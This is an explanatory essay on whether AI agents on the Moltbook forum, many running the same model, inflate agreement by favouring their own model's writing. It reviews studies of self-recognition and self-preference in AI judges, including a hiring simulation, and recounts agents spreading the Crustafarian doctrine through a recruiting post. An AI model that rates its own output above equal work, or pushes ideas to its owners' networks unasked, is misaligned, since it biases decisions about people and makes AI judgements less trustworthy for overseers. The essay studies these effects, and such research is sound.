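# Do copies of one AI model inflate agreement by favouring their own writing?

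## Agent communities and the problem of counting copies

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads text, chooses an action and carries it out through other software, without a person prompting each step. Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026 and modelled it on the discussion site Reddit. Agents publish posts in topic communities ("submolts"), comment on posts, and upvote the posts and comments they favour. People can watch, but they can post only through an agent. According to Fortune (2026), Schlicht wanted a place where bots could spend spare time with other bots.

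Within days the forum had a religion called Crustafarianism, or the Church of Molt. The name comes from a running joke about lobsters among users of the software that most of the agents run on. According to the founding agent's owner, the agent picked the name, built a website, wrote a theology and began to preach while he slept. By morning it had 64 "prophets", the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post by Scott Alexander from the forum's first week, the founding agent, Memeothy, is the First Prophet, the first 64 agents to join are prophets, and prophets may write verses of scripture.

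Two of the five tenets are that memory is sacred and that context, the text a model has in front of it while it writes, is consciousness. The central doctrine is molting, which means that an agent must shed its old shell (its code or its memories) to grow. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also lists a lobster god, Lorb, and a doctrine of survival through backups of the file that holds an agent's personality. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reproduces a recruiting post that urged other agents to carry the "Clawspel" to Discord servers, Slack workspaces and their owners' social networks.

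It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did on their own. An owner can leave the topic open, suggest one, or dictate a post word for word. Alexander suspected that human guidance or a standing prompt kept the religion going, although the owner had described it as self-organising. The number of believers may therefore partly reflect what people asked for.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, written in the forum's first days, Alexander remarked that most of the agents were the same AI, Anthropic's Claude. If sixty-four agents on one model adopted a doctrine, that would be much weaker evidence that it appeals to many kinds of mind than sixty-four human converts with different upbringings, because a single quirk of the model could account for all the agents' conversions. If models also rate their own writing above equally good writing from elsewhere, the doctrine could receive more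 votes than other readers would have given it.

### How an agent takes part

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw (formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot), an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. OpenClaw connects a language model of the owner's choice to files, messaging services and tools. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude, OpenAI's models, DeepSeek, xAI's Grok and models on the owner's own machine among the options.

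*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) explains how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner sends the agent a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's server. The agent follows the instructions to register an account and sends the owner a claim link, and the owner posts publicly on X to prove ownership. Under the same instructions, the agent adds an item to its list of periodic tasks, which is to fetch and follow a second file from Moltbook if four hours have passed since its last visit. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" timer prompts the agent to go through the list. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the timer goes off every 30 minutes by default.

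On each visit, the agent reads the feed, may comment on a post or write one, and stops. Moltbook's operators changed this routine for every agent at once by editing the second file. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived versions to date the edits. The operators cut the interval between visits to 30 minutes on 5 February, and around 1 March they added an explicit instruction to upvote whatever the agent "genuinely" enjoyed. Agents therefore upvote partly because they are told to. The instruction affects how many votes they cast, but the model's preferences can still affect where the votes go. Votes feed into karma, a score the site uses to rank content.

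*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the input that one representative agent's model receives when it writes or votes. OpenClaw assembles this input afresh each time, in a fixed order: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's identity and memory files, a record of its Moltbook activity, the instructions just fetched from Moltbook, and the recent session. This agent's fixed material came to about 25,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a 200-token post made up less than 0.8 per cent of the input. All OpenClaw agents share the template for this layout, but the contents of their identity and memory files differ.

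An agent keeps what it reads in the feed after a session ends only if it writes it to a file. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template provides daily notes and a longer-term memory file for this purpose. At the start of a session, the agent reads the log for that day and the day before, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). An agent that took no notes on Crustafarianism may not recognize it in a later session.

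The shared template can produce agreement without any contact between agents. OpenClaw's standard personality file includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." In a very similar verse of Crustafarian scripture in ForkLog's report, the speaker wakes without memory and is "only who I have written myself to be". Two agents that had never read each other's writing could plausibly both write that verse based on the file.

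### What copies share, and what they do not

Here, copies are agents that run on the same trained model, each with its own instructions, memory and conversation. They share the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Copies of Claude on two owners' laptops therefore have the same tendencies in vocabulary, taste and error. These tendencies, which copies have before they read one another's writing, are their shared prior. Reading does not change them. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, stress that no information from Moltbook conversations flows back into the underlying models.

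Willison quotes a post that shows how a shared trait might appear to an agent that has it. The agent reported that its output went wrong whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's disc protection. It wrote that the fault seemed specific to Claude Opus 4.5, but it could not tell whether the fault affected only itself or "all instances of this model".

Copies of one model can differ in everything outside the weights. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) lists the agent's persona and goals, its memory files and how much its owner intervenes. These differences can considerably affect what an agent writes. One agent whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times commented on other agents' posts from an Islamic perspective, which Alexander attributed to its job. Copies are therefore more like separate participants with the same training and different instructions than one participant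 under many names.

An account can also change models. An agent named Pith posted about moving to a different model, Kimi. It kept its name and history but ran on different weights. Models from one developer's line, such as two versions of Llama, form a model family. They are related but are not copies, and a model's preference for its own text may or may not extend to text from others in its family.

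Counting is difficult in practice for two reasons. First, the model behind most accounts is unknown. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) points out that the files that configure an agent sit on its owner's machine, where Moltbook's visitors cannot see them. Among agents that named a model when introducing themselves, Lin and colleagues found Claude most often. Second, one person can run many accounts, a problem older than language models. Weidener and colleagues cite security researchers who traced the 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 owners. Such puppet accounts inflate a count whatever model they run on. The problem of copies would remain even if every account had a different, honest owner.

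### Recognising, preferring and spreading

Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish text written by itself or its copies from text written by other models or people. Suppose a researcher gives a model two summaries of a news story, one from a copy of itself and one from another model, and asks which is its own. If it picks correctly much more often than half the time over many pairs, it has some self-recognition. The term does not imply consciousness or a sense of self.

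Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own model's text above the text of others. In the same set-up, the researcher asks which summary is better, and the model tends to choose its own. The preference is warranted if that summary really is better. A model could also recognise its own summaries and still rate them fairly, or favour them without recognising them.

Apparent spread is how widely held an idea looks from counts of posts, votes, citations and adopters. Imagine that the tenet "memory is sacred" appears in 40 posts with 300 upvotes between them, and that a dozen other agents cite it. A visitor would take it for the creed of a sizeable movement. But the numbers can rise in three quite different ways:

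- **Independent production.** Copies write the same thing without having read each other, because they have the same shared prior and perhaps the same template. Twenty agents prompted to reflect on memory might produce twenty versions of the tenet.
- **Endorsement.** Copies read a post that contains the tenet and upvote it, praise it or cite it.
- **Adoption.** An agent reads the tenet in another agent's post and then uses it in its own writing. Adoption differs from independent production only in its history, so two identical posts can be instances of different things.

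Self-preference directly affects endorsement, where one agent judges another's text. It does not affect independent production, which involves no judging. It can affect adoption indirectly, through the ranking. If copies give a post a few more votes than other readers would, the post moves up the feed, more agents read it, and some adopt the idea. These later adopters may run on any model and have no preference for the author's prose. Their own posts then give copies more to endorse.

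### What "inflation" means

Inflation here means the support an idea gets beyond what it would get if readers with no tie to the author's model judged the same posts. An idea that copies like is not necessarily inflated, because they may like it for reasons any reader would share.

In an invented example, a post reaches 100 agents, of which 60 are copies of its author and 40 run on unrelated models. The copies upvote it at a rate of 25 per cent and the others at 20 per cent, so it receives 15 + 8 = 23 votes. If all 100 readers had been unrelated to the author, it would have received 20, so the inflation is 3 votes. In general, if *n* readers are copies that upvote at rate *p*, and unrelated readers upvote at rate *q*, the inflation in direct votes is *n*(*p* − *q*). The total should also include any adopters who came only because those extra votes lifted the post, though they are much harder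 to count.

Some models may upvote more of everything, which would make them look partial to their own text even if they are not. The unrelated readers in the comparison must therefore upvote about as often overall.

Sensible votes can also inflate agreement. Copies of Claude might upvote a tip on coping with Claude's memory limits because it works for them, even though it is useless to anyone else. Their votes then make the tip look more broadly useful than it is. The definition of inflation holds the posts fixed and changes only the readers, so it does not cover copies independently writing the same thing. Twenty copies that all write the same tenet mislead a visitor who takes them for twenty independent witnesses, but they do this without favouring anyone's writing.

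### Three explanations and where they part

If agents in a community concentrate their votes on the same ideas, recognition, shared taste or deference could explain it. Under recognition, copies detect signs that their own model wrote a text and favour it for that reason. Under shared taste, different models like the same kinds of text, whoever wrote them. Under deference, agents follow what the page displays about a post, such as the number of votes it already has or an identity label, which states who wrote it or which group the author belongs to.

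All three can produce the same lopsided vote count, so the count alone is not enough to tell them apart. They imply different results when someone changes one feature of the situation and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Recognition | Shared taste | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models replace the author's copies as voters | Support falls | Little change | Little change |
| Another model rewords the post and keeps its content | The copies' extra support shrinks | Depends on whether the new wording is as appealing | Little change |
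| The site hides author names and vote totals | Little change | Little change | Support falls |
| The site displays a false author or a false vote total | Little change | Little change | Support follows the display |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real community could easily mix them. Recognition and taste are the hardest to separate. A model may have a taste that no other model shares, such as a preference for phrasing it finds familiar. Its copies would then favour its writing, and unrelated models would not, even if no copy ever identified the author. So evidence that copies prefer their own model's text doesn't show that recognition is the cause. To test that, researchers have to change how well a model recognises its text and see whether the preference changes too.

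The most direct comparison for a live forum would sort votes by which model wrote the post and which model cast the vote. Moltbook's public data do not allow this. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) notes that the site's interface gives the number of votes on a post but not who cast them.

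## The first view: copies favour text they recognise as their own

The case for recognition comes from experiments outside live forums, in which researchers know who wrote each text and which model judged it. Earlier studies had reported that models rate their own text highly. To explain this, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, hypothesised that a model prefers its own text because it recognises it.

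### The summarisation experiments

The study used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which pair every article with a human-written summary. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 then wrote their own summaries. These were one sentence of at most 30 words for each XSUM article, and three or four short highlights for each CNN/DailyMail article.

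The same models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw an article and two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary it had written. Another asked which it preferred, without mentioning authorship. The score is the judge's average confidence in its own summary, so 0.5 means no lean either way. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because order affected the judges' answers. Llama 2 reversed 89 per cent of its answers after the swap, GPT-3.5 58 per cent and GPT-4 25 per cent.

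Panickssery and colleagues report these pairwise scores for the models as released:

| Score | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.514 | 0.535 | 0.672 |
| Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.747 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.511 | 0.582 | 0.705 |
| Preference, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.431 | 0.912 |

GPT-4 clearly recognised its own summaries and favoured them. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance on both, and GPT-3.5 slightly favoured other sources on CNN/DailyMail. All three models found it easiest to tell their own summaries from those written by people. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

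In the individual test, the judge saw one summary at a time and either answered yes or no when asked if it had written the summary, or rated the summary from one to five. Recognition was harder in this test, and only GPT-4 did better than chance. GPT-4 almost always answered no, even for its own summaries, and its average confidence that it was the author stayed below 0.2 for every source. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes regardless of the source.

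GPT-4 wrote somewhat better summaries than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but the difference was too small to explain how strongly it favoured its own. The researchers collected 900 comparisons from 20 human annotators, who preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57 per cent of the time and to Llama 2's 63 per cent.

The first version of the paper contains an argument that doesn't need human judges. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had exactly the same taste, and both favoured GPT-4's summary in 60 per cent of pairs. GPT-4's score for its own text would be 0.6 and GPT-3.5's would be 0.4, for a total of 1. Random answers would give the same total. In the experiment, the total for each pair of models was more than 1, so in at least some cases each model preferred its own summary. A shared taste cannot produce that result, though each model's own taste for familiar phrasing could.

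### Changing how well a model recognises its own text

To test whether self-recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well the models could recognise their own text and measured how their preference for it changed. They did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Each example was a pair of summaries with the correct answer to "which did you write?". They trained on up to 500 examples and tested the models on articles left out of the training.

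GPT-3.5 gives the clearest result. After training on 0, 2, 10 and 500 examples from XSUM, its recognition score on XSUM was 0.535, 0.631, 0.674 and 0.896. Its preference score was 0.582, 0.618, 0.657 and 0.898, although the training never involved judging which summary was better. The same 500 XSUM examples also raised its scores on the other collection, CNN/DailyMail, from 0.481 to 0.738 for recognition and from 0.431 to 0.75 for preference. Across models and training runs, the relationship between the two scores is roughly linear.

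The evidence for Llama 2 is less clear. According to the paper's summary, both fine-tuned models exceed 90 per cent accuracy, but Llama 2's recognition scores after 500 examples range from 0.454 to 0.793. These scores average the model's confidence, so they need not match its accuracy, but the gap is large. I'd rely mostly on the GPT-3.5 results.

The researchers then tested two other explanations. Fine-tuning did not seem to have improved the models' writing, which would have made a preference for it fair. Judges slightly preferred the original model's summaries, giving those by the fine-tuned models an average score of 0.46. To check whether any fine-tuning would raise the preference, the researchers also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These models showed the same linear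 relationship between recognition and preference, and in some of them both dropped. GPT-3.5 trained on length with CNN/DailyMail articles scored 0.169 for recognition and 0.188 for preference on that collection.

This is good evidence that the two scores move together, but the training questions and the preference question look much alike, and both call for "1" or "2" as the answer. A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking it whatever the question, which would move both scores equally. The model trained to answer "1" did carry its habit over to both questions. Likewise, a model trained to pick its own summary might keep picking it out of habit, even if its preference had not changed.

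One result avoids this problem because it was measured before any fine-tuning. The more confident GPT-3.5 was that it had written a summary, the more it tended to prefer that summary. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. But if the model rated a summary as good, that could have raised both its confidence that it wrote the summary and its preference for it.

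The last experiment put a source label after each summary, either the true one or the two labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with true labels to 0.32 with false ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. With the labels swapped, both models leaned towards the text labelled as theirs. So for these models, on this material, believing a text was their own was enough to raise its rating. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason. It found that in word-association tests, models tended to favour the name of whichever model they took themselves to be.

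The label had much less effect on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4 still scored 0.89 for its own summaries when they carried another source's name, compared with 0.94 with true labels. Something in the text itself must account for most of that preference. GPT-4 may recognise its own style despite the label, or it may favour that style without recognising it as its own.

Panickssery and colleagues called their results initial evidence and suggested paraphrasing the text as a further test. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) later tested this idea and found that replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference.

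### From a preference to a shortlist

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied a case where job applicants use a model to write their résumés and employers use a model to screen them. A preference in this case would affect people, unlike a preference between two summaries of a news story.

The researchers started with 2,245 résumés that people had posted on a résumé-building site before language models were in wide use. They removed the opening summary from each and had nine models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. A judge then saw only two summaries of the same candidate, in random order, and chose which candidate's résumé was stronger. The prompt did not identify who had written them.

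They measure bias as the probability that the judge picks its own text minus the probability that it picks the alternative, so a bias of 82 per cent means the judge picks its own text in about 91 of 100 pairs. When the alternative was a human summary, six of the nine models had a bias between 67 and 82 per cent after statistical adjustment for length, tone, wording and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Mistral-7B had a bias of 28 per cent, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had none. The researchers also asked people to compare summaries for three of the models, and each model tended to choose its own summary even where the annotators judged the human one better.

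To see how this would affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds for each. Each round had five candidates, each with one summary written by a human and one by the judging model, and the judge picked four of the ten summaries. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average, but candidates with the judge's own summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The researchers warn that repeated rounds of hiring could entrench the dominant model's style among applicants.

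On a forum of AI agents, however, most rival posts come from other models, so the relevant comparison is with other models' summaries rather than human ones. Those results were mixed. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 per cent (choosing them in 56 of 100 pairs) and over Llama 3.3-70B's by 15.5 per cent. Llama showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When human judgments were used as the standard of quality, none of the three showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

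The simulation included no summaries from other models, so it cannot show whether judges favour their own text or model-written text in general. The remedies the researchers tried do not settle this either. Telling judges not to consider whether a human or an AI had written the text cut Llama's bias from 79 to 30 per cent and GPT-4o's from 82 to 61 per cent. The researchers attribute this to weaker self-recognition, but the instruction did not distinguish between AI models.

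Their other remedy worked better. Each judge voted with two small models that showed little self-preference, and GPT-4o's bias fell to 30 per cent. If that carries over to forums, a mix of models among the voters would dilute any one model's favouritism.

### The argument for agent communities

Favouritism among people often partly cancels out, because different people favour different friends. Copies of one model would all favour the same authors, and they would not need to coordinate or even know of one another. A small lean, repeated across thousands of agents, could then add up. Spelled out for a forum like Moltbook, the argument has five premises:

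1. A copy that reads a post recognises its own model's style.
2. Because it recognises the style, it rates the post above an equally good post from elsewhere.
3. This happens in ordinary reading, when nobody has asked about authorship.
4. The higher rating becomes an upvote or a citation.
5. The site's ranking turns extra votes into extra readers, and some of those readers adopt the idea.

The first four would be enough to inflate the votes on a post, but the fifth is needed to explain how a doctrine like Crustafarianism could gain believers from those inflated votes.

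Panickssery and colleagues' results support premise 1 for GPT-4 on short summaries, but Xu and colleagues didn't test recognition. Recognition is also harder on a forum, where an agent usually has no second version of a post to compare it with, and the author's persona file or owner may have shaped the wording. The post may also be a tiny part of what the model is reading, as it was for the agent that Dube and colleagues examined. Even outside forums, *Know Thyself?* (2025) later found that models were consistently poor at saying whether a text was theirs.

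The fine-tuning and label experiments are the best evidence for premise 2, but they are suggestive rather than conclusive. The hiring study shows that a preference can be large, but not that recognition causes it. The size of the preference over other models' text is also disputed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, detected no extra preference for text from the judge's own model.

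Both studies give premise 3 some support, because their judges showed a preference without being asked who wrote the text. But the judges had to choose between two versions of the same content, whereas an agent on Moltbook reads posts on different subjects and can ignore all of them. The closest test in either study had GPT-4 rate XSUM summaries one at a time, and its self-preference nearly vanished against other models. Its scores were 0.51 against GPT-3.5 and 0.534 against Llama 2, which correspond to ratings roughly 4 and 15 per cent higher for its own summaries. Differences in topic could easily outweigh a preference that small.

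Neither study tested premise 4, since no judge cast a vote or cited anything. An agent can upvote every post or none, so voting doesn't force a choice the way a shortlist with a fixed number of places does. Moltbook's standing instruction to upvote could lead agents to upvote the posts they rate more highly, but interest in a post does not reliably lead to an upvote. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million Moltbook posts and found that a post with twice as many comments has only about 1.7 times as many upvotes, while on Reddit upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments.

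Premise 5 is about the platform, and neither the summarisation study nor the hiring study provides evidence about it. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post on Moltbook gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. A few early votes from copies could therefore matter more than the same votes a day later, if they make the post more prominent while agents are still reading it.

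An experiment with a small artificial forum comes closer to testing that step. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, had groups of twelve agents post about a policy question and vote on one another's posts over six rounds. In one condition, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes, while in another it saw only the topic. The ranked feed made the agents' final posts more alike in wording, but only by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not show that the agents came to hold the same opinion. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of reading other agents' posts at all. Because each trial used a single model, every voter was a copy of every author, so there were no unrelated voters for comparison.

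## The second view: models share a taste, whoever wrote the text

If models share a taste, unrelated models support a post about as much as copies of the model that wrote it do. The forum could still look more united than people reading the same posts would.

### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour text that is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a given model. A model generates words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. On this account, a model favours its own text because it favours low-perplexity text in general.

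They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which a person compared two models' answers to the same question. Eight models judged these pairs. The researchers defined bias as how often a judge agrees with people who preferred the judge's own answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the rival's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5 per cent when they preferred the other one. Its bias of 0.52 was the largest of the eight, and three of the open models had slightly negative scores.

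The researchers could compute perplexity for six of the judges. Most of the six tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. For four of the six judges, the gap in perplexity affected the verdict about equally in both sets, so having written one of the answers seemed to have no further effect.

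This analysis leaves out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the researchers could not obtain their perplexities, so the perplexity explanation was not tested on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias. One of GPT-4's verdicts suggests a different cause. A user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may judge answers of similar quality by how closely each answer matches the model's own policies.

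The familiarity explanation also doesn't settle whether models share a taste. The same prose may be familiar to all models trained on much the same text, or each model's own prose may be most familiar to it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need several models that write texts and judge one another's.

### Five models as writers and judges

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, ran such an experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model described 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each of which already had a human-written description. For the products, the models worked from features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human listing, so that both descriptions covered the same facts.

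The same five models then acted as assistants. Each saw a human description and a model's description of the same item, in both orders, and chose which item to recommend. Human research assistants did the same task for the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The figures below show how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
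|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Only 13 people took part, six for each collection, so the human figures are rough. But the gap of 53 percentage points between people and models on GPT-4's product descriptions is too wide for a few unusual participants to explain. On GPT-3.5's film summaries, the two groups hardly differed.

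Laurito and colleagues asked whether models discriminate against human writers. They suggest that model-written prose may have a halo effect, making a model view the item described more favourably. This effect could occur even if no model preferred its own prose to another model's.

### The own-model premium

Dmitrij Żatuchin looked for such a preference in the same data. His re-analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, arranges the results for each collection in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Each cell holds the share of choices in which judge *j* preferred writer *i*'s text to the human text. The re-analysis splits that share into parts:

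*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall level, *a*ᵢ is the extra appeal of writer *i*'s text to every judge, and *b*ⱼ is judge *j*'s extra leniency towards all model-written text. The bracket equals 1 when the judge is also the writer and 0 otherwise. So γ, the own-model premium, is how much a model favours its own text after subtracting *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise.

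A table for two models is small enough to work by hand. An early version of the experiment, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives these shares for one set of product descriptions:

| | GPT-3.5 judges | GPT-4 judges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's text | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4's text | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.885 |
| Average | 0.815 | 0.75 | 0.7825 |

GPT-4 chose its own descriptions over human ones 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's descriptions 89 per cent of the time, so GPT-4's high rate is not good evidence of self-preference. GPT-3.5 chose its own descriptions 12 points more often than GPT-4 chose them, but it also chose model-written descriptions more often overall, by an average of 6.5 points.

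With no premium, the expected share in a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For GPT-3.5 judging itself, that is 0.68 + 0.815 − 0.7825 = 0.7125, and the actual share of 0.74 is 0.0275 higher. The share for GPT-4 judging itself is also 0.0275 above expectation, and the other two cells are 0.0275 below. The premium is the difference between these deviations, 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

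A shortcut is to subtract the average of the other cells from the average of the own-model cells, which gives 0.81 − 0.755 = 0.055. This works for a table of any size because every writer and every judge appears exactly once among the own-model cells, so their general effects cancel out. The same calculation gives −0.005 for the scientific abstracts in the same early version, but two models are too few to settle the matter.

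With five models, chance can still produce a premium, so Żatuchin used a permutation test. If authorship makes no difference, it should not matter which judge counts as a writer's "own". Five judges can be matched to five writers in 120 ways. The test recalculates the premium for each matching and counts how many give a value at least as large as the true matching does.

| Collection | Premium | 95% interval | Matchings with a premium at least as large | Smallest detectable premium |
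|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 24% | 0.045 |
| Paper abstracts | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 74% | 0.046 |
| Films | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 7% | 0.085 |
| All three | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 14% | 0.034 |

The last column gives the premium that the test would detect in 80 per cent of simulated repeats. Across all three collections, the estimated premium is about 2 percentage points, and the data fit both no premium and one of 4 points. The experiment would almost certainly have revealed a premium of 10 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The general appeal of GPT-4's product text is a much larger effect, as the five judges chose that text 77 to 95 per cent of the time.

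A more common method, which treats all 21,828 choices as independent, would have reached the opposite conclusion, because it makes the combined premium look highly significant. But the cells vary about four times as much as independence allows. For instance, GPT-3.5's verdict on GPT-4's film summaries came out at 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70 in three runs with the same prompts. More trials with the same models would not remove this noise, so a better test needs more models. Żatuchin estimates that eight models with 200 trials per cell would detect a 5-point premium as reliably as five models with 3,000.

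The order of the descriptions could also have hidden a model's preference for its own text. Position decided 72 per cent of Llama 3.1's choices about its own product descriptions, compared with 26 per cent of its choices about other models' descriptions. This made it look 19.5 points less favourable to its own text. On items where it made the same choice in both orders, it was 1.9 points more favourable. Similar checks on three other rows of the tables found no hidden preference.

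The result has important limits. The judges always compared a model's text with a person's, but on a forum of agents they would compare models' texts with each other. None of the five models is more recent than 2024, and later models may recognise their own style better or favour it more. Żatuchin declares that he runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share one taste matters to that business. The counts are public, so others can check the arithmetic.

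### A case where the premium is larger

The same calculation gives a different result for an experiment on question answering. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models a question with two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. For the questions Żatuchin used, only the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each served as both writer and reader.

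All four models leaned towards the model-written passage, even though it was wrong. GPT-4 answered only 18 per cent of these questions correctly when it read its own passage beside the correct one. Tan and colleagues traced part of the lean to features that could attract any reader. The model-written passages repeated more of the question's wording and were complete, whereas retrieval systems cut articles into pieces of a fixed length. When the researchers cut off the model-written passages in the same way, GPT-3.5's lean fell from 0.75 to 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1.

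Żatuchin found an own-model premium of +0.148 on top of this shared lean, the largest value from any of the 24 possible matchings. The scale is twice as long as a scale of shares, so the premium corresponds to about 7 percentage points, which is still almost four times the combined estimate for products, papers and films.

Żatuchin gives two reasons for caution. The readers favoured passages by other models in their family almost as much as passages they wrote themselves, so the preference may be for the family's writing in general. A model's own passage also tends to repeat the answer the model would give anyway, so a reader may favour the passage for its answer, regardless of who wrote it.

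Other figures suggest that the reader's prior beliefs don't fully explain the premium. Tan and colleagues repeated the test using only questions where the reader's answer without any passage matched neither passage's answer. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, the premium, calculated with the shortcut above, is 0.13 before this filter and 0.115 after it. On a second collection of questions, it is 0.11 both times. The comparison is imperfect because each pairing of writer and reader had its own set of questions.

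The evidence on model families is also mixed. In Laurito and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other's text slightly less than the formula predicts, but one pair of relatives is weak evidence. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges score only other models' output. According to Żatuchin's summary, the judges came from four families of open models and raised their relatives' scores by 3.4 to 8.4 points. If that holds on a forum, a newer version of Claude would be a less independent voter on an older Claude's post than a model from another company would be.

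### The same choice of content

Laurito and colleagues kept the item the same and changed the prose describing it. But on a forum, a post's subject also affects whether it gets picked. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different companies pick the same content when they choose which papers to cite.

The researchers collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt showed a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, reassigned the years and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts. The baseline was a simulated model that cited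 the same number of papers, chosen at random from the same 30.

Each model gave between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent of its citations to the 12 papers it cited most, compared with 15.6 per cent under random choice. Although each paper had appeared about 30 times, each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, while random choice left almost none.

The researchers built a preference map for each model, showing how much more or less often it cited each paper than random choice would. The maps of different models correlated at 0.65 on average, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. The correlation was only a little higher between models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83) than between models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70).

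This agreement does not seem to depend on wording. Eleven models rewrote all the titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini then chose from each rewritten set. Its new maps correlated with the original at 0.92 or higher, and the lowest correlations came from rewrites that had changed the meaning. When the researchers moved a title and abstract to a different author, year and place in the list, the model's preference moved with the text. The models favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied work.

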